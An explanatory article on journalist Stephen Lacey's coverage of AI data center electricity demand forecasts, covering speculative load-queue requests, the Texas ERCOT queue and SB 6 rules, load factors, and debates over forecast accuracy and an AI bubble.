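# Stephen Lacey's coverage of AI data center load growth forecasts

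## Who Stephen Lacey is and how a data center enters a power forecast

Stephen Lacey is a business journalist and podcast host who covers the energy transition, the shift of power, transport and industry away from fossil fuels. He is executive editor of Latitude Media, a trade publisher he co-founded, and hosts its weekly podcast *Open Circuit*. Since 2024, he has increasingly covered data centers, the buildings full of servers that run AI systems, and how much electricity they will need. Utilities, analysts and grid operators (the bodies that run regional power systems) estimate this in load growth forecasts. In the industry, "load" means electricity demand or a customer that creates it, and a load growth forecast projects how much demand will rise by a given year. Power plants and transmission lines take years to build and decades to pay off, so companies commit money based on these forecasts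 long before anyone can check them.

### Career and shows

Lacey began his career in the clean energy press, with editing jobs at Renewable Energy World, Climate Progress and Greentech Media. In 2013, while at Greentech Media, he launched the discussion podcast *The Energy Gang* with Jigar Shah, a clean energy investor, and Katherine Hamilton, a policy consultant and lobbyist. By Lacey's account in Latitude Media's *Three influential voices reunite for Open Circuit*, the three built an audience in the tens of thousands. They hosted the show together until 2021, when Shah left to run the U.S. Department of Energy's Loan Programs Office, which lends to energy projects.

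Lacey also started his own company that year, according to Greentown Labs' *Member Companies*, a directory kept by a Boston-area incubator. He and Scott Clavenna, now its chief executive, called it Post Script Media and made podcasts. In October 2023, the company raised $4 million to move into research and daily news and renamed itself Latitude Media, according to Axios' *Post Script Media raises $4M* (2023). Lacey's show in this period was *The Carbon Copy*, a narrative news program that his company co-produced with Canary Media, a clean energy news site.

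The *Energy Gang* trio reunited on *Open Circuit* on February 14, 2025. Hamilton has since retired, and on the first episode of 2026 Lacey introduced her successor, Caroline Golin, who had spent seven years at Google and had been its global head of energy market development and innovation (Latitude Media, 2026). The line-up has been less fixed since then. By spring Lacey was calling Golin a "frequent" co-host, and the credits for early August 2026 list Lacey, Shah and a guest, Nate Adams.

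Shayle Kann, an investor at the venture firm Energy Impact Partners, hosts *Catalyst*, another show in the same network. Lacey is its executive editor. Latitude Media ran a long interview on the show with Jonathan Koomey, a researcher who has measured computer electricity use since the 1990s and who doubts many current projections. Kann asked the questions, and Lacey's role was editorial oversight.

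### What kind of publisher Latitude Media is

Latitude Media describes itself as an independent business-to-business company whose readers work at utilities, project developers, investment firms and technology companies. Those readers include people who make load forecasts and people whose projects appear in them. One of its newsletters, *AI-Energy Nexus*, goes out every Wednesday and covers load forecasts and data center developers' energy strategies.

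Part of the money comes from sponsors and conferences. On.Energy, which sells battery storage to utilities and to companies that manage data centers, sponsored *Open Circuit* in 2025. In August 2026 Lacey interviewed the chief executive of Arbor Energy, which makes small gas turbines, for an episode labeled as partner content in Latitude Media's *Open Circuit* feed. The episode's blurb describes the turbine as a potential answer to the power shortage facing data centers. Latitude Studios also makes a podcast with Google, *Where the Internet Lives*. Lacey's job includes both editorial and commercial work. His Latitude Media author page lists editorial coverage, live events and "creative partnerships" among the things he helps shape.

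The guests and co-hosts have commercial interests too. Brian Janous, who appears often, was vice president of energy at Microsoft and then co-founded Cloverleaf Infrastructure, which finds land, secures electricity for it and offers the site to data center companies. Golin spoke at a Latitude event while at Google, later ran an energy advisory firm, and by spring 2026 was chief growth and policy officer at NRG, a power company. Shah's firm, Multiplier, helps clean energy companies and their backers sell at a good price.

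Many of these people benefit when electricity demand rises. This is usual in trade journalism, because people who know a market well tend to work in it, and it doesn't prove that any particular statement is slanted. Their interests also differ. Janous has argued on the show for getting more out of the existing grid before building a new one, a position that someone selling turbines would be unlikely to take. These connections are context for judging who is speaking, and so is Koomey's hour on *Catalyst*.

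### From AI for the grid to power for AI

Lacey first covered AI as a tool. In The Carbon Copy's *Live* (2023), an episode from April 12, a panel discussed the most compelling uses of AI in energy, such as grid modeling and the integration of renewables. Two months later his company held its first conference, Transition-AI, in Boston. The announcement, Post Script Media's *In-person event for experts and operators in today's electricity system* (2023), listed sessions on where AI was already useful to utilities, electric vehicle charging and virtual power plants (fleets of home batteries and appliances that an operator runs as one plant). A second conference in New York that October had the same themes. Neither published program covered the power that AI itself would consume.

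Latitude Media addressed that question on October 25, 2023, though Lacey did not present the story. *The AI wild card for data centers* (2023) carried a piece by the writer Erin Wong, introduced by the editor Lisa Martine Jenkins, on how AI was complicating the largest technology companies' plans to run on clean power. It looks like an isolated early report; sustained coverage begins in 2024.

Lacey's coverage shifted in March of that year, when he ran an interview with Janous on *The Carbon Copy* about the AI energy boom and the limits of the grid. A week later he returned to AI as a tool in Latitude Media's *Data is the achilles heel for AI in the power system*, talking to Titiaan Palazzi of the data company Snowflake about software that predicts demand. The forecasts they discussed use smart-meter readings to predict demand a few weeks ahead, so that an energy retailer can buy the right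 amount of power. Palazzi described a utility that saved more than $5 million in one month this way. A load growth forecast covers years, and meter data can't show whether a company will build a data center in 2030. Near the end, Palazzi said that data centers' efficiency gains might be running out and that a lack of power could hold AI back.

On May 8, 2024, Lacey chaired an online panel for Latitude Media's *Transition-AI* titled "Can the Grid Handle AI's Power Demand?", which listed demand forecasting as its first theme. He then released the discussion as an episode of Latitude Media's *The Carbon Copy* that called energy the "primary bottleneck" for AI. The program for the year's main conference, Latitude Media's *Transition-AI 2024* (2024), covered both AI tools for utilities and the "unprecedented load growth" that AI data centers were causing.

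The focus shifted in 2025, when Latitude Media's *Transition-AI 2025* covered backlogs in grid connections, data centers built beside power plants, and whether the grid could take such large customers. Lacey questioned Rob Gramlich of the consultancy Grid Strategies and Anuja Ratnayake of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, about which projects were real, in a session on stage in Boston released as Latitude Media's *Piecing together the AI load growth puzzle*. That December, Lacey wrote for Latitude Media (2025) that the 2023 questions had been "big and optimistic" and that the talk had since moved to financing risk, the order in which projects get built, and grid planning.

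### From a request for power to an investment plan

A data center enters a power forecast when a company asks the local utility for a certain number of megawatts at a certain site by a certain date. In the December 2025 article, Lacey gives the example of a hyperscaler (a company such as Google or Microsoft that runs very large data centers) asking for 1,000 megawatts within two years. The applicant may also be a developer that has land but no tenant yet. A customer of this size, called a "large load", can overload nearby lines and substations, so utility engineers have to study what it would take to connect it. In Texas, this requirement starts at 75 megawatts.

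While the study is pending, the project sits in the load queue, the list of large customers that have asked for a connection. The queue's total is the sum of all requests, including phantom requests, which are speculative or duplicate applications that are unlikely to become working data centers. A utility may give an applicant a will-serve letter, a written statement that it will supply the site, but Allison Clements, who has served on the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, told the 2025 conference that such letters "don't mean anything anymore."

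Next, the utility's planners turn the queue into a forecast. They start with a baseline for ordinary demand and add large loads on top. For each project, they estimate whether it will be built, how much of the requested power it will draw, and when. If planners count half of a 10,000-megawatt queue instead of a quarter of the same queue, their forecast rises by 2,500 megawatts.

Where utilities share a grid operator, the operator gathers their figures, adjusts them and publishes a regional forecast. PJM does this for the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest. Elsewhere, a single utility may both make the forecast and build to meet it.

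A utility uses its forecast to justify new plants and lines to state regulators, who decide what customers will pay for. PJM uses its forecast to decide how much capacity to buy at auction, where it pays generators to be available in a later year. This can cause trouble when the forecast changes after the auction. Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Planning the grid in an age of uncertain demand growth* recounts that PJM lowered its outlook for demand growth in January 2026, only weeks after expectations of a boom had pushed its auction to record prices. Lacey's article argues that if utilities and regulators cannot trust the requests in the queue, the investors who come after them have little to go on either.

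The process was loose because total U.S. electricity use hardly grew for most of the two decades before the AI boom, so planners could rely on what Lacey calls econometric forecasting. They related past demand to population, income and economic activity, and projected those forward. This method works when millions of small customers change their habits slowly, but it handles a single enormous customer badly. On a system whose highest demand is 10,000 megawatts, Lacey's hypothetical hyperscaler would add as much demand as ten years of growth at 1 percent a year, and planners could not predict it from population figures.

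Data centers had given planners little reason to change. Koomey told Kann that the computing output of data centers rose about sixfold between 2010 and 2018 while their electricity use rose 6 percent, because chips improved and work moved from companies' own server rooms to efficient hyperscale sites. (By Koomey's numbers, electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2005, so the notes to Lacey's May 2024 episode oversimplify when they describe 25 years of flat data center demand.) In Latitude Media's *Grid utilization vs expansion*, Janous recalled that the industry had overbuilt in the 2000s, leaving spare capacity that made it fairly simple to connect a data center of 50 or 100 megawatts.

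Shah and Golin disagree about how to describe those years. Shah said in January 2026 that data center companies had been "stealing" capacity from the public since about 2012, helped by discounted rates and by LED lighting, which had freed up supply. Golin replied that industrial customers had received such discounts since the 1950s and that the spare capacity would otherwise have gone unused. Both accept that there was spare capacity, which affects how carefully utilities forecast. A utility with idle plants loses little if it misjudges a new customer, so it has little reason to demand deposits or proof of a tenant. Golin added that by the time the surplus ran out, the industry had not built power plants for about ten years and had forgotten how.

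The two industries also plan over different periods. Golin said technology companies know their needs about two years ahead at best, while utilities plan power over 30 years. Janous said the wait for a new gas plant and a major transmission upgrade is five to ten years, yet chief executives still call him wanting power in twelve months. A utility therefore has to either build early based on a guess or wait until the customer is certain and deliver the power late.

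### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

Forecasts of data center demand use two kinds of unit that are easily confused. Gigawatts, each equal to 1,000 megawatts, measure power, which is how much electricity a customer draws at one moment, while terawatt-hours measure energy, the amount used over time. A 1-gigawatt load that runs for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours, and a 25-gigawatt load uses 219 terawatt-hours. For comparison, Koomey cited an International Energy Agency range of 220 to 340 terawatt-hours for all the world's data centers in 2022.

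Real customers do not run at full power all year. Engineers express this as a load factor, which is average power use divided by peak power use over a period. With a load factor of 80 percent, the same 25 gigawatts would use about 175 terawatt-hours a year. The grid as a whole has a much lower load factor because it has to be large enough to meet peak demand, which may last only a few hours a year. Lacey, summarizing a report by the consultancy Brattle, told listeners that the U.S. grid is in use only about half the time.

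Shah complains that technology companies spent years buying enough wind and solar energy to match their annual consumption in megawatt-hours and calling themselves 100 percent renewable, though those purchases did little to guarantee power at the hour when everyone needed it. The industry calls that guaranteed power capacity. "The entire conversation is about capacity," Shah said, and Golin agreed that the energy teams at Google and its rivals had never had to deal with a shortage of it.

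Published forecasts also differ in whether they cover energy or peak demand. The Electric Power Research Institute projects that data centers could take more than 9 percent of U.S. generation by 2030, which is a share of energy. Grid Strategies estimates that data centers will account for roughly 90 gigawatts of growth in peak demand by the same year. Comparing the two requires assuming a load factor.

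## How speculative requests inflate the load queue

Developers pay little for a place in a load queue, and a site with a promise of power can be worth a great deal. They therefore apply at more sites than they will build on and request more power than they will use. Each utility records the requests it receives but usually can't tell whether another utility has received the same ones.

### Why developers apply so often

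Companies that do intend to build have good reason to apply in several places. In a March 2025 Latitude Media article on "phantom" data center requests, Lacey's colleague Bianca Giacobone reported that the developer Flexential often negotiates with several power companies at once to see which request will work out first. Jason Carolan, Flexential's chief innovation officer, told her that only a couple of years earlier the company could get power almost anywhere in the country within a year. By 2025 it was selling its facilities two or three years ahead and asking power companies for plans five to seven years out.

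In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to build one 300-megawatt data center and files requests with five utilities, planning to take the first good offer. Together, the requests add 1,500 megawatts to the five queues. If each utility counts only half of the request in its forecast, the five still plan for 750 megawatts, two and a half times what the developer will use. The forecasts would add up to the correct total if each utility counted one-fifth, but none of them knows there are five applications. Even then, each would plan for 60 megawatts, although one will have to supply 300 and the other four will supply none.

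Other applicants have no data center in mind. Kann and the energy analyst Nat Bullard discussed them in January 2026 on Latitude Media's *Catalyst*. Bullard said that nobody who wants to build one hospital picks seven to ten possible sites across four or five states. Kann thought the comparison missed most of what was happening in Texas, where many applicants develop every site that looks promising, betting that they can sell or lease it once it has power. Bullard largely agreed, but added that data center builders can then choose among those sites. He also saw some of the same habits in the large-load queue as among wind and solar developers. Those developers, he said, plan far more projects than they build and would be "silly" not to seek the largest connection a site could get.

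A rule requiring developers to disclose duplicate requests can expose one project filed five times. But if five speculators each file for a different piece of land, none of them has a duplicate to disclose, even if only one tenant is looking for a site.

Power plants that want to connect to the grid must meet standard transparency requirements, but when Giacobone wrote, most places had no disclosure rule for large loads. Bullard said that because states regulate large-load requests separately, nobody can match an application in one state against the same project in another.

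### Lacey's interview with Peter Freed

Lacey's fullest discussion of speculation is his interview with Peter Freed. Freed spent nearly a decade at Meta, where he was director of energy strategy, before founding Near Horizon Group, a consultancy for utilities and technology companies. They spoke on stage at the Transition-AI conference in Washington in December 2024. Lacey published an edited version in Latitude Media that week as *Data center growth ‘dwarfs’ anything we’ve seen in computing history* (2024), and the recording ran on the outlet's *Open Circuit* in February 2025.

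Lacey first asked what signals made a McKinsey estimate of 50 gigawatts of demand by 2030 look possible, and whether developers would build multi-gigawatt campuses or keep to blocks of about 200 megawatts. He then asked which problems utilities most often brought to Freed.

Freed said utilities were mainly trying to work out how real the demand was. In 15 years in and around the data center business, he had seen nothing like the current level of speculation. He thought "process" was too strong a word for how utilities handled these requests, which in many cases was "just a spreadsheet on someone's computer". A project that the state wanted for economic development could easily move to the top. This had worked while demand was flat and utilities were glad of any new customer, but it stopped working once "two people and their dog in a pickup truck" could decide to become data center developers.

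Freed was confident that utilities' projections would be wrong, partly because he had seen duplicate requests himself. He did not say how many, and Lacey did not ask, turning instead to which power technologies could serve the new demand between 2027 and the early 2030s. The interview is therefore good evidence that duplicate filing happens, but not of how common it is. Freed's firm advises utilities that face this confusion, so he has some interest in describing it. But he also told Lacey he was "extremely bullish" on data centers, so he was not playing down the industry.

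He later told Giacobone about a second kind of duplication, in which technology companies looking for sites were receiving the same project several times and took a while to notice. He said their energy teams were so busy separating good offers from junk that they had no time for creative work.

### Two attempts at a cancellation rate

Giacobone found two figures for how often requests are dropped. Brian Fitzsimons is chief executive of GridUnity, which sells software that power companies use to process connection requests. He told her that applicants or the utility had canceled nearly 30 percent of the applications submitted in 2024 to one GridUnity customer, among the largest utilities in the country. Interconnection.fyi, a database of grid queues, listed 521 public requests from large loads since 1996, and developers had withdrawn 162 of them, or 31 percent.

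The two figures are close, but neither is a national rate. Fitzsimons was describing one unnamed utility and one year of applications, some only a few months old when he spoke, so more may have dropped out later. The database covers only places that publish their requests, such as New York's grid and a public utility district in Chelan County, Washington. Giacobone noted that it is incomplete even there, because many withdrawn and finished projects have disappeared from the public record. It also includes requests from years when hardly anyone was speculating on data centers.

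Both figures count applications, not megawatts, so they don't measure how much demand went away. Cancellations also don't reliably identify speculative requests, because a serious developer may withdraw after learning what a new substation will cost, and a speculator can stay in the queue for years if staying is free.

### The Texas queue

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, publishes its queue regularly, so the queue's growth is easier to follow. Latitude Media reported that the queue reached about 226 gigawatts in November 2025, up from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024, and that large data centers made up about 77 percent of it. Bullard compared the November total with the state's peak demand of around 85 gigawatts.

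The queue shrank slightly early in 2026, when ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) for March recorded some cancellations. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributed the jump that followed to many customer requests submitted by one utility, Oncor. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, which compiles ERCOT's slides, shows an increase of 172 gigawatts in March alone, about twice the state's peak demand. An increase that large in one month probably reflects when Oncor submitted its paperwork more than any change in developers' plans.

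The Texas queue totaled about 438 gigawatts by late May, and data centers made up almost 90 percent of it (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By early August, the estimate was 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*).

Very little of the load in the queue is running. ERCOT separates projects that have submitted no studies from those under review, those with approved studies, those with permission to switch on, and those it has observed drawing power. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) for February lists 8,876 megawatts of large loads with permission to switch on. Customers' individual peaks that month added up to 3,998 megawatts, and their highest combined draw at any one moment was 3,846. By lli-radar's count, the March figures were 9,042 megawatts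 approved to switch on and 3,883 observed running, or about 2 percent and 0.9 percent of the May queue.

Most of the requests are recent, and Freed told Lacey that a data center takes three to four years to deploy, so even a queue made up entirely of real projects would have little running at this stage. The 0.9 percent figure is therefore not a success rate. Age alone is a weaker explanation for the gap between approved and observed power, because the approved customers already have permission to switch on. Some may still be installing equipment, and others may have asked for more power than they will ever use, but ERCOT's totals do not separate the two.

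Demand could still be large even if the queue is padded, as Brian Janous argued on *Catalyst* in 2024 when he said it would be large even without "zombie requests." His company sells powered sites to data center developers, so he gains if people believe him, but simple arithmetic supports his argument. If developers built only a tenth of the 474 gigawatts, they would add about 47 gigawatts, more than half of the state's peak demand. By comparison, Kann put all the data centers in the United States at about 30 gigawatts roughly two years before his talk with Bullard. Nobody has shown that a tenth is the right share, and the share can't be determined from the queue total. Kann said that most of the Texas queue clearly would not get built, but he took its growth as a sign that developers think they can build on a large scale in Texas.

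Supply also limits how much load Texas can connect. Latitude Media reported that the state added about 23 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025. At a similar pace, ERCOT could not serve the whole queue by 2030 even if every project in it were real.

Planners in Texas disagree about how much of the requested power to count. Bullard compared two projections of the state's electricity use in 2030. Transmission companies expected about 1,600 terawatt-hours, while ERCOT expected about 1,000. He explained that the companies include everything customers ask them to build, while ERCOT's projection reflects what it thinks will happen. The companies also earn money by building, so they have little reason to trim the requests.

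### Disclosure, fees and proof of readiness

In an op-ed for the trade publication Utility Dive, Freed and former federal energy regulator Allison Clements proposed publishing the owner, location and size of each project in the queue. The technology companies expected to use a site could then judge whether its developer was credible. Fitzsimons told Giacobone that many developers object because the business is so competitive, and he suggested publishing the details without names. He also wanted public maps of where the grid has spare capacity, which would let developers rule out bad sites without filing requests.

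The Pennsylvania utility commission's final order of May 2026 requires utilities to keep public information on large-load requests and the status of their studies, according to PA Environment Daily (2026).

Publishing the queue would make duplicates easier to find, but it probably wouldn't stop speculation. Power plant developers already face transparency rules, and Bullard said wind and solar developers still plan ten projects for every one or two they build. For this reason, Fitzsimons also wanted applicants to pay fees that rise with project size and come due as the request advances. Utilities would also check whether the applicant had shown it could build a data center. Flexential has gone further by paying for substations before the power company builds them.

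Texas combined these ideas in Senate Bill 6, which covers new loads of 75 megawatts or more. Latitude Media reported that Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill in July 2025, but it became law in June. Moore (2025) wrote on June 5 in *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* that the bill would take effect by June 23 unless Abbott vetoed it.

The law requires the state's Public Utility Commission to make large customers disclose similar requests under review elsewhere in Texas. If two of the five utilities in the made-up case were in Texas, the developer would have to disclose that those two requests overlapped. It would not have to mention the other three, so the Texas queue could still include a data center that ends up in Ohio.

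The commission published a draft of the main connection rule on March 12, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. Particle.news' *Texas Regulators Propose Strict Interconnection Rules for 75‑MW‑Plus Power Users* puts the proposed price of a study at no less than $100,000 for a load of 75 to 249 megawatts and $300,000 for a larger one. Before the study began, the customer would have to show that it controlled the site and was ready to proceed, and it would post security of $50,000 per megawatt.

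For the 300-megawatt project, that means a $300,000 study fee and $15 million in security. Filing the same project with five Texas utilities would take $1.5 million in fees and tie up $75 million in security. The developer would also lose most of the security by withdrawing. Under the terms in Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*, the utility would recover its costs and then refund only 20 percent of what remained. If the utility had spent $5 million on the project, the developer would get back $2 million of its $15 million.

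Charges like these would probably deter a developer as small as Freed's two people and their dog, but they would be less likely to deter a rich company that wants to keep several sites as options. A deposit also doesn't prove that a speculator has found a tenant.

Latitude Media reported that the commission had until December 2026 to finish the transparency rules. Compute Law Blog said the December 31 deadline applied to a separate rule on dividing transmission costs, and that the commission might adopt the main connection rule as early as April. It is unclear whether the commission has adopted either rule.

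ERCOT has changed how it studies requests and will assess projects in groups, starting with one called Batch Zero. ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) describes the new rules, which the commission approved on June 18, 2026. Bryan Clark of the law firm Bracewell (2026) said developers had submitted about 205 gigawatts for Batch Zero. This is less than half of the queue but more than twice the state's peak demand.

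On August 3, Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue, and ERCOT delayed Batch Zero. ERCOT staff had to vet the first 300 projects, and none would move forward until mid-December, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. In September, Weber (2026) reported in *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* that ERCOT was checking whether the projects were ready to build. ERCOT told the commission in its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) that classifying these projects late would delay its long-term load growth forecast, and with it the assessment of whether Texas will have enough power.

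## How much of the forecast demand the coverage treats as real

Forecasters have to judge how much of the requested power developers will use. Since early 2025, Lacey has said a large increase in demand is coming. He has been less sure about its size and about whether the AI companies behind it will make enough money to sustain it.

### Alarm and doubt in 2024

At the start of 2024, most forecasts were for 25 to 30 gigawatts of data center demand over the next six years, according to Latitude Media's year-end review (2024). That January, Koomey told the outlet that people needed to "calm the heck down" because nobody knew what would happen.

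Lacey took rapid growth as given in his March interview with Brian Janous, *New demand is straining the grid. Here's how to tackle it*. The episode's notes cite projections that data centers' energy demand could double in the next couple of years. When Janous joined Microsoft's energy team in 2011, he measured new demand in tens of megawatts. In 2023 he saw it jump within about six months, but he thought utilities could cope if they planned creatively.

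In May, Lacey asked a panel whether the growing concern was justified. Latitude Media listed the speakers as Janous, Michelle Solomon of the policy group Energy Innovation, and John Belizaire, who runs the data center developer Soluna. Two of the three had a business interest in data center growth.

Lacey also asked Katherine Hamilton on *The Carbon Copy* whether the issue was overhyped or underhyped. She recalled in February 2025 that she had answered "overhyped" because she thought solutions existed. She was judging how hard it would be to meet the demand, so her answer is compatible with a high forecast.

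The December review makes the forecasts look far more dramatic by mistakenly reporting that Grid Strategies found U.S. electricity demand could more than quadruple in five years, to 128 gigawatts. That would put current demand below 32 gigawatts, although Texas alone peaks at around 85. RTO Insider's *Grid Strategies’ 5-year Demand Growth Forecast Rises* correctly reports that utilities expected peak demand to grow *by* 128 gigawatts, or 15.8 percent, to 947 gigawatts by 2029. The growth forecast had more than tripled since the 2023 edition, which may explain the mistake.

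### DeepSeek and the size of the wave

On February 5, 2025, Lacey recorded an episode of *Open Circuit* about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just released a cheap AI model. He said the model performed as well as American models with a tenth of the computing power and energy. Technology and utility stocks had fallen as investors wondered whether the industry needed so many data centers.

Lacey told Jigar Shah that he agreed with Shah's first reaction, which was that an enormous wave of demand was still coming even if DeepSeek's claims were true. According to Latitude Media's transcript, Lacey reasoned that people would find more uses for cheaper models, and that running them for all those users would still take many data centers.

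Shah said that about 25 gigawatts of new load was "credibly signing contracts" for delivery by 2030. Lacey treated this as the base level and put McKinsey's 50 gigawatts at the upper end. Shah's figure counts contracts while McKinsey's is projected demand, so the gap between them doesn't measure speculation.

Lacey added that Peter Freed had accepted McKinsey's estimate, though he did so before the DeepSeek news. Freed's evidence was that the largest technology companies had announced more projects in 2024 than in any earlier year. He also thought some of those announcements had been brought forward from 2025, which would make the jump look bigger than it was. He expected the new load to start arriving in earnest in 2027 and 2028.

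Lacey then raised the opposite possibility. He said nobody knew how the AI companies would make money and asked, if they were overbuilding, "how big is the bubble?" Shah answered that data center companies should pay for the infrastructure whether or not they use it, but he didn't estimate the size of a bubble.

According to the episode's notes, data centers' electricity consumption will triple by 2030, but in the conversation Shah described a doubling, from roughly 170 terawatt-hours a year to roughly 350. Tripling from the same starting point would bring it to roughly 510.

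### Koomey's case against long forecasts

Koomey gave the most thorough objection to these projections in his March 2025 interview with Shayle Kann. He had seen a similar alarm around 1999, when a couple of researchers claimed that the internet would use half of all U.S. electricity within a decade and that computers already used 13 percent. Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tallied the actual use and got 3 percent.

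Koomey told Kann, according to Latitude Media's transcript, that every projection rests on two assumptions: how much computing people will want, and how efficiently the industry can supply it. If people want ten times as much computing and each unit takes a fifth of the electricity, consumption doubles. Forecasters often leave both assumptions unstated. For AI, Koomey said, they usually use the number of processors the chipmaker Nvidia plans to sell as the growth forecast. But Nvidia may sell fewer than it plans to, and customers may learn to do the same work with fewer chips.

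Kann replied that load can keep growing without infinite demand for AI, as long as demand exceeds what the industry can build. Shortages of transformers, labor, power and chips already limit how much that is. If efficiency improves, companies can use the savings to run more AI. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to use can increase total consumption. Koomey said such rebound effects are generally small, around 10 to 20 percent, and he questioned how much customers would pay for AI. He was willing to grant Kann's point only for the next few years.

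Koomey expected shortages to push the industry toward efficiency. When engineers at Berkeley wanted a 40-megawatt supercomputer, the lab's director told them the power wasn't available, and they redesigned it to run on 16 or 18. He thought a burst of growth would most likely be followed by a slower period, as happened after 2005, but he wouldn't say when the slowdown would come. He said planners could see two or three years ahead from projects already under way, which is less than the five years covered by a 2025 forecast for 2030. Anyone who claimed to know data center demand in 2035, he said, was making it up.

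In *If you think new electricity load growth is a crisis, think again*, Koomey also accused utilities of stirring up a sense of crisis out of self-interest, using incomplete data.

### The 166-gigawatt forecast

Lacey's coverage has relied heavily on Grid Strategies, the consultancy led by Rob Gramlich, which has added up the forecasts of utilities and grid operators every year since 2023 (Grid Strategies, *Load Growth Forecast Reports*). In November 2025, *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) put the total at 166 gigawatts of growth in summer peak demand by 2030. Data centers accounted for about 90 gigawatts, or 55 percent. Nine months earlier, Shah had attributed 85 percent of load growth to more manageable sources such as electric cars, heat pumps and small factories.

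The 166 gigawatts is the sum of what utilities expect, and the consultancy thinks it is too high. Wilson and colleagues compared the data center portion with two outside figures. The investment bank TD Cowen had projected 65 gigawatts of new demand by 2030 based on expected chip shipments, and the tracking service Cleanview listed about 60 gigawatts of projects due to start before 2029. Wilson and colleagues concluded that utilities were overstating data center growth by roughly 25 gigawatts.

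The comparison is reasonable but rough. TD Cowen's projection, from May 2024, was about 18 months old and used the kind of input Koomey distrusts. But chip supply does limit demand, because a data center without processors draws little power. Cleanview may also have missed some projects.

John Wilson, the lead author, told Latitude Media for *One US load growth estimate quadrupled in just two years* (2025) that "the data center number is too high." But he told Utility Dive that he wouldn't call it an overestimate "that changes the story," since about 140 gigawatts of growth would remain. Wilson thought utilities might be counting customers who were considering several sites, and also suggested that construction delays could push the full 90 gigawatts back to 2032. Many of the power plants won't be needed at all if utilities are counting duplicate requests, but construction delays would only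 postpone the need for them.

Past errors have instead been underestimates. In 2022, utilities expected peak demand to grow by 18 gigawatts by 2025, and Wilson and colleagues put the growth at 25 gigawatts. They call this the actual figure, although it comes from the forecast for 2025 that utilities filed in 2025.

The report also shows that very large campuses were becoming more common than Lacey and Freed had expected. In the DeepSeek episode, Lacey agreed with Hamilton that developers would favor blocks of about 200 megawatts, because few places could supply a campus of one to five gigawatts, and Freed expected much the same. By November, sites of a gigawatt or more made up about 35 of the 60 gigawatts Cleanview was tracking. Sixteen of them were due in 2026 and 2027, and around half of those were already under construction.

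Latitude Media's article on the report needs two corrections. It compares the 166 gigawatts with 64 the year before, which makes the forecast appear to have more than doubled. The 64 excludes late updates that had raised the 2024 total to about 128, while the 166 includes a late 16-gigawatt update from SPP, a grid operator in the central United States. Measured against 128, the increase is about 30 percent. The article also says AI and data centers used less than 2 percent of U.S. electricity in 2024, although Koomey cited a Berkeley Lab estimate of 4.4 percent for 2023.

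### What the load factor describes

Wilson and colleagues found that utilities expected electricity use to grow even faster than peak demand, by 1,394 terawatt-hours over five years. The 166 gigawatts of new load would use about 1,454 terawatt-hours if it ran nonstop for a year, so its implied load factor is 96 percent. Wilson told Utility Dive that he first thought this was a mistake.

The 96 percent covers all new load, including factories, oil fields and electric cars. Data centers run at less than that. Dominion reported 82 percent for large data centers in Virginia in 2024, and Duke Energy plans on 80 percent for new large loads. Data centers with a combined peak of 90 gigawatts would use about 757 terawatt-hours a year at 96 percent, 646 at 82 percent and 591 at 75 percent. The highest and lowest figures differ by 166 terawatt-hours, nearly as much as Shah thought all U.S. data centers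 were using in early 2025.

If data centers run at a load factor of 82 percent, the remaining 76 gigawatts of growth needs a load factor of about 112 percent to make up the total. A figure above 100 percent is mathematically possible because electric heating adds consumption in winter without raising the summer peak, which is why New York's new load works out at 150 percent. But Wilson suspected that some utilities were assuming 95 to 100 percent for large loads, which few sites could reach because data centers have to shut down for maintenance. Those utilities would overestimate how much energy they need even if their peak forecasts were right.

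### The bubble and the limits of scaling

Lacey returned to the bubble in the second half of 2025. In August he released the conference session with Gramlich and Anuja Ratnayake. In its notes, Latitude Media asked how to plan a grid when half of new U.S. load could come from data centers, and claimed that capital spending on AI had "blown past all U.S. consumer spending" in the previous two quarters.

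Lacey repeated a version of this on air in October, in Latitude Media's *How do we know if we're in an AI bubble*. It can't be true of total spending, because consumer spending makes up roughly two-thirds of the economy and his guest, the technology analyst Azeem Azhar, put investment in AI and data centers at about 1 percent. The usual claim is that AI investment added more to economic *growth* in early 2025 than consumer spending did, which is possible because AI investment was rising fast from a small base.

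Azhar also gave a better answer than Shah to Lacey's February question. He tracks five gauges of a bubble, including investment as a share of the economy and revenue as a share of investment. He was worried that generative AI brought in only about 16 to 20 percent of what companies were spending on infrastructure. But revenue had grown from almost nothing in 2022 to between $60 billion and $80 billion a year, and he called the overall picture mixed.

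In December, Latitude Media published an article questioning whether more computing power would keep producing better AI. It is unconfirmed whether Lacey wrote it. The article cited Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, who held that enormous spending had not fixed their basic flaws, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought the "age of scaling" was giving way to a period of research. It argued that load growth would become harder to predict in the long run if returns to scale were flattening, but still called demand "very real" for the time being.

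Evidence from 2026 goes against the suggestion that AI progress was stalling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored above the earlier trend on Epoch's capabilities index. Companies also kept buying hardware. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, after growing faster in 2023.

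Neither finding settles how much electricity AI will need. Better models may come from better methods as well as larger data centers, as Sutskever expected. New chips also do more work per watt, so doubling computing power takes less than twice the electricity.

### Forecasts and consumption in 2026

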